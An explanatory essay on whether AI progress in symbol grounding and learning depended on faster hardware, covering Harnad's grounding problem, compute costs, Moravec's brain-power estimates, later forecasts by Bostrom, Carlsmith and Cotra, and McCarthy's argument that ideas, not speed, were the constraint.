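# Computing Power and AI Progress: Do Grounding and Learning Depend on Faster Hardware?

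## What grounding, learning and computing power mean in this debate

For most of the history of artificial intelligence (AI), programs manipulated words and numbers without any connection to what they stood for, and they learned much less from experience than a young animal does. One camp of researchers blamed slow computers. The roboticist Hans Moravec, for example, estimated that the machines of the day had far less processing power than the brain. Another camp argued that nobody yet knew what program to run, so a faster computer would only have produced the same failures sooner. A third view is that a machine's words can't be about anything until it has senses and can act, and that speed alone provides neither. The dispute is hard to judge partly because people use "grounding" and "faster hardware" to mean several different things.

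### The symbol grounding problem

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1990) asked how a symbol could mean something to the system that uses it, and not only to the people who read the output. He was writing about symbol systems, in which a computer combines arbitrary tokens by explicit rules that refer only to the tokens' shapes. A person can read the token HORSE as standing for horses. But the program would run the same way if someone replaced every HORSE with X17, so the meaning seems to be in the reader's head.

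Harnad's own illustration is a dictionary. Suppose someone who knows no Chinese tries to learn it from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in other Chinese words. Each look-up leads from one meaningless string of characters to several more. Harnad thought this difficult but perhaps possible for an adult, since people who decipher ancient scripts do something similar, with the help of a first language and their experience of the world. His second version takes that help away: the learner has no first language, only the dictionary. This he thought impossible, and he added that access to everything ever written in Chinese would not change matters. (He took up language models, which learn from text on about that scale, in *Language Writ Large* (2024).)

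Harnad argued that plugging in a camera leaves the hard part of grounding unsolved. The camera delivers only a pattern of light, and the system still has to work out which patterns come from horses.

He proposed building symbols from the bottom up. The lowest layer consists of what he called iconic representations, analog copies of the patterns that objects produce on the senses. These are enough for judging whether two views look alike, but not for naming, because there are endlessly many horse images and they blend into images of mules and donkeys. So a second layer, of categorical representations, keeps only the features that reliably separate horses from everything a viewer might confuse with them. Names attach to this second layer, and the system can then combine them into descriptions. If "horse" and "stripes" both rest on sensory categories, then "zebra" can be defined as "horse" plus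 "stripes", and a person who had never seen a zebra could recognise one at first sight.

The sensory base need not be large. *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues, 2014), a study on which Harnad also worked, treated four English dictionaries as networks, with an arrow from each defining word to the word it defines. A learner gets stuck wherever definitions run in a circle, so a sufficient starting vocabulary must include at least one word from every circle. The smallest such vocabularies had 373 and 452 words for two learners' dictionaries and roughly 1,100 and 1,400 for two bigger ones, a little over 1% of the words in each. These figures are approximate because the analysis used only the first meaning of each word and ignored syntax, and for the bigger dictionaries it found sets that were only close to the smallest. If this picture is roughly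 right, the difficulty lies in grounding the first thousand or so categories, and definitions could in principle supply the rest.

In a footnote to the 1990 paper, Harnad wrote that grounding is strictly a problem for people who want to explain minds. He saw no reason for an engineer to demand grounding from a program that does its job without it, though he suspected that robotics and machine vision would benefit. Harnad (1993), in *Symbol Grounding is an Empirical Problem*, also denied that grounding equals meaning, since it is logically possible for a robot to handle the things its words refer to just as people do and still mean nothing by those words. Researchers can test only whether a system picks out, names and describes things correctly, and the argument about computing power concerns that capacity.

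### Why learning comes into it

Some category detectors might be inborn. But evolution could hardly have prepared an animal for every category it would need, so Harnad concluded that a learner must get most of its detectors from experience. He proposed a neural network as a possible mechanism. The network receives sensory patterns with feedback on their correct names, and adjusts its connections until it finds the features that distinguish the categories. He later described the network as a placeholder for any mechanism that could find those features.

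Cangelosi and Harnad (2000) simulated such learning in *The Adaptive Advantage of Symbolic Theft Over Sensorimotor Toil*. They put small simulated creatures on a grid of 400 cells with 40 mushrooms. Each mushroom had five yes-or-no features, only two of which determined what a creature should do with it. Creatures could learn a category by "toil", meaning trial and error with correction, or by "theft", meaning from the calls of others. Those that learned by theft always did better than those that learned by toil. But someone has to learn the first categories by toil, or the definitions become circular again.

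Toil takes a lot of computation even in this toy world. Each creature had a network of 21 units and took 2,000 actions in its life, with a round of learning at each. With 100 creatures in a generation, that makes 200,000 rounds of learning per generation to sort mushrooms by two features, and the creatures received those features ready-made. A photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels holds a million brightness values, none of them labelled "black spots", so the learner has to discover the spots for itself.

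The amount of computation needed for learning is roughly the number of examples multiplied by the computation each one requires. Raw sensory data tend to increase both. If, as Harnad argues, grounding rests on learned sensory categories, then grounding requires this computation too, and slow computers could have held it back.

How large the cost is, the account leaves open. A better learning method might manage with fewer examples, and so might a machine with more structure built in from the start. Nor is all of the cost calculation. Cangelosi and Harnad describe toil as a real-time process that depends on the consequences of acting, and a robot that has to drop a hundred cups before it can hold one will not drop them any quicker because it has a better processor. (In a simulation it would, provided the simulated cups behave enough like real ones.)

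### Compute and its units

Compute is the amount of calculation a task uses. It is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each operation is one addition or multiplication of numbers in the format computers use for decimal fractions. FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measures how fast a machine calculates. The older debate used MIPS, millions of instructions per second, which also measures a machine's speed. MIPS and FLOP/s do not convert neatly, because an instruction is one step of a program and may involve no arithmetic, while a single instruction on a modern AI chip can trigger many multiplications.

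A formula from Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, connects the amount, the rate and the price:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Nvidia's H800 chip has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Chips rarely reach their peak in practice, and Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% of it for the main phase of training. At 25%, one H800 performs about 9 × 10¹⁷ operations an hour. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would then need about 1.1 million chip-hours, which would cost about $2.2 million at $2 per chip-hour, and a thousand chips would finish it in 47 days. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a language model from xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, five hundred times as much.

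Training compute is the computation used to produce a model. Inference compute is the computation used each time someone runs the finished model. OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, according to press reports collected by Epoch AI. Experiment compute is the computation used to test ideas before and between the large training runs, and it is easy to overlook because it doesn't result in a named product.

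Computing power for experiments may well be the largest item in research budgets. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models took only 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development spending on compute in 2024. For two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares over roughly the following year were 12.3% and 22.6%. The rest covers experiments, but also generating artificial training data and training models that were never released. These are shares of spending, and experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so the final runs' share of FLOP is probably somewhat higher.

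Counting only final training runs, and not experiments, can reverse a conclusion about compute. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, even though its final training run was smaller. Someone who looked only at the final runs might infer that progress had come to need less compute.

### What "faster hardware" can mean

People who say that AI needed faster hardware to progress may mean that each chip had to get faster, that each calculation had to get cheaper, or that more chips had to be connected. These changes have happened together for so long that people tend to treat them as one trend.

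According to Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's GB300 has roughly 200 times the performance of its P100, a chip from 2016. It also costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation, so performance per dollar has risen about 37 times. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) tracks this kind of measure, in FLOP/s per inflation-adjusted dollar. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of chip that does most AI work.) Prices can also differ for reasons that have little to do with engineering. Google's TPU v6e chip offers nearly six times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's H100 in Epoch AI's data, partly because Google pays its manufacturing partners close to the cost of production, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's profit margin.

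Pilz, Sanders and colleagues found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that the computing power of the leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5 times a year from 2019 to 2025. About half of that growth came from better chips and half from more of them, with chip performance and chip count each rising 1.6 times a year. The Summit machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory had 27,648 AI chips in January 2019, and xAI's Colossus had 200,000 in March 2025. Over the same period, the leading systems' electricity demand doubled each year and their hardware cost rose 1.9 times a year. Computing power per dollar of hardware therefore rose only about 1.3 times a year (2.5 divided by 1.9), so most of the growth came from higher spending.

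Chips are still growing in both number and power. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and because the newer ones are more powerful, the total compute doubled, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. It attributes this growth to more chips, better chips and companies letting training runs go on for longer, which doesn't require more or better hardware.

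Which meaning of computing power matters depends on the task. A walking robot has a fraction of a second to react to a slipping foot, so even thousands of remote chips won't help if the connection is slow. A training run divides well among thousands of chips, so a rich company can make up for slow chips by buying more. For a researcher on a fixed grant, price matters most.

### Necessary inputs and binding constraints

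The claim that AI needed more computing power can also be true in one sense and false in another. The economic term "binding constraint" helps distinguish the two. *Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005) advises governments of poor countries to start with the most binding constraint on growth, the one whose relaxation would have the largest direct effect. A country that taxes foreign borrowing heavily may gain almost nothing by lifting the tax if its firms have money but lack reasons to invest. In AI, the binding constraint is the input whose increase, with the others held fixed, would speed progress most.

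A hypothetical laboratory has ten researchers, each of whom can prepare and analyse two experiments a week. Its 1,000 chips provide 168,000 chip-hours a week, and each experiment takes 14,000 chip-hours. The researchers can therefore handle 20 experiments a week, but the chips can run only 12, so a queue builds up.

| Situation | Researchers can handle | Chips can run | Experiments finished per week |
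|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20 | 12 | 12 |
| Twice the researchers | 40 | 12 | 12 |
| Twice the chips | 20 | 24 | 20 |
| Four times the chips | 20 | 48 | 20 |
| Original chips, but each experiment needs half the compute | 20 | 24 | 20 |

At first, compute limits progress, so adding chips raises output, while adding researchers only lengthens the queue. Once the laboratory has doubled its chips, the queue disappears and the number of researchers becomes the limit, so the next thousand chips add nothing. Compute is necessary in every row, since without chips the last column would be zero, but it limits progress only in the first two rows.

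The bottom row makes it harder to separate speed from ideas, because a researcher who halves the compute each experiment needs helps this laboratory as much as a second thousand chips would. The example also treats all experiments as equally good, which they are not. With 20 proposals for 12 places, the staff can pick the most promising, so a larger team might help a little even while there is a queue.

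The two claims need different evidence. To show that an ability needed modern hardware, it is enough to show that no program for it could have run on older machines in a reasonable time. To show that hardware was the binding constraint in, say, 1985, one must argue that researchers at the time would have got further with their existing methods on faster machines than with better ideas on the machines they had. The opposite case, in which the hardware is already sufficient and only the method is missing, is called hardware overhang.

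## The case that grounding and learning need much faster computers

Harnad's account leaves open how much computation grounding takes. The researchers who blamed slow computers thought it took an enormous amount, far beyond what a laboratory of the 1970s could buy. Their argument has five premises:

1. Symbols mean something to a system only if they rest on its senses.
2. Reasoning and planning must likewise rest on learning, because a system has to find out from experience which actions lead to which results.
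3. Sensing and learning both involve processing huge streams of raw data.
4. The computers that AI researchers use are too slow for this by several orders of magnitude.
5. Researchers therefore spend their effort on shortcuts that need less computation, and such shortcuts may not exist.

If these claims are all correct, computing power was what limited AI progress, and a researcher in 1976 had more to gain from a faster computer than from a better theory. Harnad made the claim about symbols. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, argued that reasoning depends on learning. Moravec did the calculations about speed and criticized the shortcuts.

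### Hibbard on what a brain learns

*Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research*, a short 2004 paper by Hibbard, starts from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to favour behaviour that brings rewards. But a reward may arrive long after the action that earned it. Similarly, a chess player who loses on move 40 has to work out which earlier move was the mistake. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Hibbard thought that brains solve it with a simulation model of the world, which lets them trace an outcome back to its causes.

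A brain has to learn this model too, with accurate prediction as the reward. Hibbard suggested that a brain that learns to predict how its view will change as its body moves may develop a three-dimensional map of its surroundings. By predicting further ahead, it may learn to divide the view into objects, sort them into classes and expect different behaviour from each class. This resembles Harnad's category learning, except that nobody has to tell the learner the right name, because it can check each prediction against what it sees next. It gets this feedback whenever its eyes are open, so how much it learns may depend largely on how much it can process.

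Hibbard described language as the way brains share parts of their models with one another. He thought that language represents most of the model, so a program for language would have to connect to details in most of a brain's other processes. He noted that people who wanted to solve the symbol grounding problem first had already made this point. For example, a listener who hears that the soup is too hot to carry upstairs needs to know something about soup, burns, full bowls and stairs.

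A slide in Hibbard's talk *Super-Intelligent Machines*, which covered the same themes, was headed "Reason and Planning Grounded in Learning". The 2004 paper explains how this might work. Chess players and mathematicians learn from the success or failure of their plans. With practice, a step that once took conscious thought becomes quick and automatic, so they can use it as a single element in a longer plan. On this view, a programmer who writes the rules of logic into a machine gives it the end product of learning without the experience that would show it when to apply those rules.

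Hibbard's 2004 paper suggests that success might depend on finding the right configuration of learning and remembering processes. It does not claim that computers were too slow. In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), Hibbard called the inventor Ray Kurzweil overly optimistic for expecting intelligent machines in about 30 years; his own estimate was about 100 years. In *The Technology of Mind and a New Social Contract* (2008), he did expect "relentless improvements in computer technology" to produce machines that match brains during this century, but he added that nobody yet knew how to design good enough learning algorithms or simulation models.

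Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2012), in *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, mostly discussed whether advanced AI would be safe. Hibbard observed that programs that learned language statistically, from large amounts of real use, had done better than programs that followed linguists' rules. His observation supports the claim that intelligence has to be learned, and it suggests why the learning might take a lot of computation. But neither of them blamed slow computers for the lack of advanced AI, so the claim that this need for computation held the field back requires another source.

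### Moravec's argument for raw power

*The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (Moravec, 1976), by a young roboticist at Stanford, made the bluntest version of this case. It began with animals. In one example, an octopus wants a lobster in a corked fishbowl. It probes the bowl, retreats to its lair, then returns, wraps three tentacles around the bowl and one around the cork, and pulls. The last common ancestor of octopuses and people was something like a hydra, with a primitive net of nerves, so evolution produced intelligence at least twice by trial and error. Moravec concluded that intelligence need not be as hard to construct as people assumed. He thought the cleverest animals all had large nervous systems: around a hundred billion neurons for near-human intelligence, compared with about a million for a bee.

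Moravec then compared AI with powered flight. Without enough power for its weight, an aircraft is "heartbreakingly difficult" to get off the ground, but with enough power even a roof shingle will fly. Engineers can refine the aerodynamics once they have some bad aeroplanes to learn from. Moravec believed that AI still lacked the power to get off the ground. He wrote that researchers already had brute-force solutions to most of its problems, but that the machines were too slow to run them. People were therefore looking for less demanding methods, even without evidence that such methods existed. With more power, they could test rival methods against each other and use the results to improve them.

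The history of flight supports his argument less than he supposed. Samuel Langley, whose steam-powered aircraft he cites as an example of too little power, successfully flew unmanned steam-driven models in 1896. Langley's full-sized machine of 1903 had a petrol engine of about 50 horsepower and crashed into the Potomac twice. Flight did require some minimum of power, but nine days after the second crash the Wright brothers flew with about 12 horsepower. They had better propellers and had worked out how to control an aircraft in the air.

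The case for faster computers also depends heavily on whether brute-force solutions existed. They did in chess, because programmers already knew how to search through possible moves and a faster machine could search more of them. It is much less clear what program would have learned to recognise a horse in 1976, even on a computer a million times faster. John McCarthy, who directed the Stanford laboratory where Moravec worked, thought the field lacked ideas rather than speed.

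People take shortcuts for other reasons too. In *Ben vs. the AI academics* (2004), Ben Goertzel, who was developing an AI system called Novamente, replied to a correspondent, apparently Bill Hibbard, who had complained that most of the systems at a recent meeting were dead ends because their designers had started from logic and added learning later. The correspondent made an exception for Deb Roy's work on vision and language. Goertzel answered that Roy's earlier software had learned to connect words such as "apple" with sights and movements, but that the newer software did more complex things through control routines Roy had written by hand. He pointed out that academics often need a working demonstration for their funders, and that his own team had hand-coded a language module because a commercial project needed one. When a colleague asked Roy how he would ground prepositions, Roy had no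 approach yet because he knew of no good way to represent that kind of knowledge, and a faster computer would not obviously have helped with that.

### The estimates of 1976

The unit in Moravec's calculation for vision is one simple operation, such as sharpening edges, applied to every point of a million-point picture.

He assumed that the eye handles ten pictures a second. He estimated that the visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one such operation, so he credited it with a thousand operations on each picture. That gives 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 operations a second, each on a million points.

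For the computer he used the PDP-10, a standard machine in AI laboratories. A carefully hand-coded program needed at least ten seconds to apply one operation to a picture of 256 × 256 points. A million points is about 16 times as many, so the same operation would take 160 seconds, and the machine managed 1/160 of an operation per second. Dividing one rate by the other gives the gap:

10,000 ÷ (1/160) = 1,600,000

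Moravec then cut his estimate by a factor of ten because a general-purpose computer can skip operations on parts of a picture where they would be useless, and he rounded the result down to 100,000 PDP-10s. The factor of ten is a guess. The earlier figure of a thousand also depends on a guess, that the whole thickness of the cortex computes as intensively as the retina.

He made a second estimate for the whole nervous system, using information theory. If a device can move from its present state to any of N equally likely next states, and the change takes t seconds, its "compute power" is log₂(N)/t bits per second. He assumed 40 billion neurons, each of which either fires or doesn't, and can change every thousandth of a second. That makes 2 to the power of 40 billion possible next states, and a compute power of 4 × 10¹³ bits per second. The PDP-10 executed about a million instructions a second.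 Each instruction selected one of 2⁵ operations, 2⁴ registers and 2¹⁸ memory locations, which comes to 27 bits, or 27 million bits per second. Many sequences of instructions end in the same state, however, and after correcting for this he arrived at 8.5 million. He put the gap at about a million. (His figures actually give nearly five million, but he was working in powers of ten.)

This measure is highest when every next state is equally likely, so a brain whose neurons fired at random would score as well as one that was solving a crossword. It gives an upper limit on what 40 billion switches could do in a second, but doesn't measure how much of that capacity a thinking brain uses. Moravec called his assumptions "not unassailable".

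Researchers could use only part of their machine's power. By the same measure, he estimated that time-sharing cut each user's share of a PDP-10 by a factor of ten, and that programming in a high-level language cut it by another factor of ten. A researcher who ran interpreted code might have a thousandth of the machine's power left.

Moravec expected the gap to close quickly. The price of electronics had been falling tenfold every five years, and he predicted that it would fall a hundredfold in the next five years, as microprocessors spread, and another tenfold in the five after that. On this forecast, a million dollars would buy the hardware for human equivalence in about 1986, but that did not happen.

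### The estimate of 1998

Two decades later, Moravec (1998) tried again in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* with a better starting point, the retina, which is the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understood it unusually well, and robot vision programs by then performed similar functions.

A human retina sends about a million signals down the optic nerve, each for an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image, and it does so about ten times a second. Vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions for one such detection. So:

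100 instructions × 1,000,000 detections × 10 per second = 10⁹ instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS

Moravec estimates that the brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina. Multiplying his estimate of the retina's computing power by that ratio gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS, for the whole brain.

In 1976 he had estimated that the whole brain was equivalent to about a million PDP-10s, or roughly 10¹² instructions per second, so his estimate had grown a hundredfold. The growth came mainly from how he extrapolated from the retina to the whole brain. His figures for the retina itself were similar. The PDP-10 took ten seconds to process 65,536 points, which is about 150 instructions per point, close to the 100 he used in 1998.

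His figures also allow scaling from the retina to the brain by neuron count instead of volume. He puts the retina at 100 million neurons and the brain at 100 billion, a ratio of 1,000, whereas the ratio of volumes is 100,000. Scaling by neurons therefore gives 10¹² instructions per second instead of 10¹⁴. Much of the brain's extra volume consists of wiring and connections between neurons, so there is a case for counting it, but the retina calculation doesn't show how much computation the wiring does.

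Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so it would have had to run at about 3 million MIPS to match Deep Blue at chess. That is a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, but he had no separate measurement of that efficiency. If his estimate for the brain had been ten times higher, one three-hundredth would have seemed plausible too.

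In the 1998 argument, the need for learning follows from the size of the genome. An insect has about a hundred thousand neurons and a genome of a few hundred million bits. That is thousands of bits per neuron, enough to specify the wiring. A person has 100 billion neurons but a genome of only a few billion bits, or a few hundredths of a bit per neuron. Most of the detail in a human brain must therefore come from experience.

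Moravec had also noticed that programs learned more as computers got faster. On a 1-MIPS machine, the best vision programs were small and tuned by hand. At 100 MIPS, a program could compare its input with many hypotheses, using so many adjustable numbers that a learning procedure set them better than a programmer could. Programs for reading printed text changed similarly. Those of the late 1980s, on machines of about 10 MIPS, used hand-made detectors for parts of letters. Once computers passed 100 MIPS, some programs learned unusual typefaces from examples. Sphinx II, a speech recogniser that Raj Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon demonstrated in 1992, used a 15-MIPS workstation with 100 MIPS of special circuitry. It learned its word detectors from hundreds of hours of speech recorded by thousands of volunteers.

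This is better evidence for the case than the flight analogy because it suggests how speed could change the kind of program people write. But it does not separate the effect of speed from that of everything else that improved over those years, such as learning methods and the amount of recorded speech. According to Moravec, the machines that ran AI programs also stayed near 1 MIPS until about 1990, so there was little variation in speed to learn from before then.

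### From running a brain to training one

Both of Moravec's figures are rates. They concern the computer needed to run a mind, but learning takes a total amount of computation, spread over time. A rough way to get one from the other is to multiply the rate by the length of a life so far. A person of 32 has lived for about 10⁹ seconds:

10¹⁴ instructions per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²³ instructions

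A PDP-10 would have needed about three billion years for this. If the total is even roughly right, nobody in 1976 could have trained a machine from raw experience unless the learning method needed far less computation than the brain's. Here the brain-based figures do support the case for faster computers, since even if they were a thousand times too high, the training would still have taken three million years.

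By 2020, OpenAI had trained GPT-3 with about 3 × 10²³ floating-point operations, three times Moravec's lifetime figure. Training Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 5,000 times that figure, and one more year of fivefold growth would bring the largest training runs of 2026 to about 25,000 times.

These comparisons are rough, partly because instructions do not convert neatly into FLOP. Many of the 100 instructions in an edge detection would fetch a brightness value or compare two numbers, which adds nothing to a count of FLOP. A chip that trains neural networks, meanwhile, performs many multiplications that a careful programmer would have left out. The comparisons could easily be off by a factor of ten in either direction.

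A brain and a language model also use their operations very differently. GPT-3 learned from about 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and used around 10¹² operations on each. By Moravec's figures, a brain receives ten million image points a second and performs 10¹⁴ instructions in that time, or about 10⁷ per point. GPT-3 received no images and used the equivalent of a lifetime's computation on text. Its failure to develop the abilities of a 32-year-old is therefore weak evidence about whether 10²³ operations is the right number for the way animals learn.

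The lifetime total also leaves out evolution. Hibbard, following the computer scientist Eric Baum, pointed out that an immense evolutionary computation had given brains built-in expectations about the world that make learning more efficient. A newborn animal starts with these expectations, while a machine must get them from its designers, its data or extra training. This changes what Moravec's octopus shows, because the trial and error that produced it ran for hundreds of millions of years across entire populations.

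Each animal has to learn for itself, but robots can run copies of one trained program, an advantage Moravec saw in 1998. He imagined a factory computer, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own processor, that would do the learning for every robot a company sold. If the robot's processor ran 10¹⁴ instructions per second, the factory computer would get through a lifetime's 10²³ instructions in about twelve days. AI companies now train language models in a fairly similar way.

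### Other estimates from the brain

Later estimates kept the approach and changed the inputs. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1997), the philosopher Nick Bostrom accepted roughly Moravec's 10¹⁴ as a lower figure and calculated an upper bound from synapses, the connections between neurons. He assumed 10¹¹ neurons with 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second at each synapse and 5 bits in each signal. The product is 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which he gave as 10¹⁷ operations per second. This upper figure counts every signal, useful or not, whereas Moravec's method assumes efficient programs that reproduce what a large group of neurons achieves.

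Joseph Carlsmith compared several such methods in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. He thought 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, which he stressed might be very hard to create. He put the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10%.

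In the same year, the foundation asked one of its senior researchers, Ajeya Cotra, for a forecast, as the blogger Scott Alexander recounted on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022). According to Alexander's essay on her report, she assumed that an artificial system would be about ten times less efficient than nature and would need 10¹⁶ FLOP/s to run. A Japanese supercomputer could already do ten times that, but Alexander explained that training a system takes a far bigger computer than running it.

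| Estimate | Basis | Operations per second | Total over 10⁹ seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1976 | possible states of 40 billion neurons | about 10¹² | 10²¹ |
| Moravec, 1998 | retina, scaled by volume | 10¹⁴ | 10²³ |
| Bostrom, 1997 | every signal at every synapse | 10¹⁷ (upper bound) | 10²⁶ |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | several methods compared | 10¹⁵ probably enough, over 10²¹ unlikely | 10²⁴ to 10³⁰ |
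| Cotra, 2020 | brain, plus a penalty for worse design | 10¹⁶ | 10²⁵ |

The last column simply multiplies by a lifetime, and Cotra gave that method little weight. She relied more on what researchers knew about training neural networks. In outline, her calculation was:

training compute = FLOP per second × seconds per example × number of examples

The number of training examples needed grows with the size of the network, so a brain-sized network needs a great many. The length of each example depends on how long the system must act before it can tell whether it did well. Feedback on guessing the next word takes a moment. If the skill is running a company and the feedback takes a year, each example is about 30 million times as long as one that lasts a second, and the computation needed for training rises in proportion. Cotra also estimated that nervous systems had performed about 10⁴¹ FLOP over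 the whole course of evolution. She then projected falling computing prices, rising budgets and better algorithms to estimate when somebody could afford the training run. Her central estimate for AI that would transform the economy was around 2050.

The faster computing power grows, the less an error in such an estimate matters. Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ and 10²¹ differ by a factor of a million. At the historical rate that Moravec used in 1976, tenfold every five years, computing power would take thirty years to grow that much. If the compute in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, it would take less than nine years.

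### Yudkowsky's objection

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, attacked this whole approach, including Moravec's and Cotra's forecasts. He argued that the amount of computing power a brain uses reflects one particular design, and that an artificial system will probably work differently. Its builders might need far more computation than a brain uses if they understand little about what they are doing, or far less if they understand it very well. Because compute is only one of several unknowns, a precise estimate of it does not tell us when AGI will arrive. Yudkowsky suspected that Cotra's date was too late because a new kind of method could make her projections irrelevant within a few years.

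Cotra's defenders pointed out that she included a rate of algorithmic improvement and spread her probabilities over estimates that differed by many orders of magnitude. They also argued that the next big idea might take decades to arrive or need more computation than current methods. Finally, they argued that an estimate like hers could still work as an upper limit, because if known methods would succeed with a certain amount of compute, a better idea could only bring the date forward. This last argument holds only if known methods would succeed at some size, which was still in dispute in 2021.

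Events have since supported Cotra's view on that point. On the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026), Alexander credited her report with getting the effects of scaling right and predicting the current boom, and thought most of the critics who challenged its assumptions had turned out to be wrong. He also thought a date in the 2050s for human-level AI was no longer plausible, with most current forecasts falling between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Cotra's forecast now looks too late, whereas Moravec's first was far too early. If the current forecasts are right, Yudkowsky had good reason to expect an earlier date than Cotra did. But progress so far has come largely as Cotra described, from companies training much bigger neural networks.

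## The case that ideas are the constraint

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", answered Moravec's 1976 essay within three weeks. In a page of notes, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he doubted that the ideas of the day would produce human-level intelligence or vision even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec thought necessary. He believed that existing computers could reach human-level intelligence if programmed well enough, but he was less sure about vision, writing only "perhaps".

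He also conceded that the shortest path to AI "may well include" the million-fold increase that Moravec wanted. This is consistent with the rest of his view, because a computer can be fast enough to run the right program and still be so slow that researchers take decades to find it by experiment.

### McCarthy's test for brute force

McCarthy called it "simply false" that researchers already had brute-force solutions to most AI problems, and he used Moravec's own figures to suggest a test. If the human visual system performs a thousand operations on a picture, and a PDP-10 needs 160 seconds for each, the PDP-10 could do the same work in 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. The newer KL-10 would take about nine hours. That is too slow for a robot but fast enough for an experiment, so anyone who had a brute-force solution to vision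 could have demonstrated it overnight.

This argument works well for a program that a person has written in full, but less well for one that has to learn. If the program needed a million pictures before it could recognise a chair, processing them at nine hours each would take about a thousand years. Slow computers could have kept researchers from finding out whether such a method worked.

McCarthy also rejected the idea that AI should use neural networks because animals do. He argued that evolution can reach only some of the possible designs, so an engineer may find a better one. He was right that one doesn't follow from the other, but neural networks did become the basis of today's leading AI systems.

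McCarthy held to his view for another thirty years. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled McCarthy's joke that the field needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) wrote that the computers of thirty years earlier were "fast enough if only we knew how to program them". He argued that when a program needs a great deal of computation to match a person, its designers don't understand how to do the task efficiently. Chess programs had reached grandmaster level by substituting computation for understanding. Go programs still played badly, he thought, because a Go player has to divide the board into separate fights, analyse each one and then consider how they interact, and researchers did not yet understand that skill well enough to program it.

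Nine years later, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players using learned networks and a lot of search. Nobody had first worked out how people divide the board and written that into the program. This result is consistent with McCarthy's rule, under which heavy computation is a sign that the designers lack understanding. But the rule is a poor guide to what holds the field back, because a program can gain an ability that its designers don't understand.

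McCarthy noted that if progress depends on a missing idea, nobody can say when it will arrive. In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence I* (2018), the roboticist Rodney Brooks compared AI to the search for gravitational waves. Rainer Weiss outlined a successful detection method in 1967, when lasers and computers were already in wide commercial use, but the first detection came in 2015. Brooks suspected that human-level AI would take hundreds of years. That now looks much too slow, but his example shows how long a field can struggle after the basic technology is commercially available.

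### Why speed buys little in an exhaustive search

There is a mathematical reason to value methods over speed. Suppose a program plans by trying every combination of choices, with ten options at each step. To look *n* steps ahead, it has to check 10ⁿ combinations. A machine that can check a million of them in the time available sees six steps ahead. A machine a million times faster can check 10¹², which is only twelve steps. In general:

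extra steps = log(speed-up) ÷ log(options per step)

Even McCarthy's billion-fold speed-up would add only nine steps. In chess, where a player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, a million-fold speed-up would add fewer than four steps.

A better algorithm can slow the growth in the number of combinations a program must search. In two-player games, alpha–beta pruning skips lines of play that a sensible opponent would never allow. In the best case, it reduces the number of positions to examine to roughly its square root, so the same machine can search about twice as many moves ahead in the same time.

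| Positions the machine can check | Steps ahead when it checks everything | Steps ahead with the best possible pruning |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 6 | 12 |
| 10⁹ | 9 | 18 |
| 10¹² | 12 | 24 |
| 10¹⁵ | 15 | 30 |

On the slowest machine in the table, pruning helps as much as a million-fold speed-up, and on the faster machines it helps even more. A good algorithm therefore increases the benefit of each hardware improvement rather than making hardware irrelevant.

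Dividing a problem can save even more, which is why McCarthy's remark about Go matters. Twelve choices with ten options each give 10¹² combinations. If the problem splits into two independent halves of six choices, the program has to check only 2 × 10⁶, or 500,000 times fewer. The saving in Go would be smaller because fights on the board affect each other. Moravec had made a similar point in 1976, explaining that evolution and engineers avoid an exponential search by designing small parts first and then combining them. He added that the result is probably less efficient than the best possible design, which is one reason to want powerful hardware.

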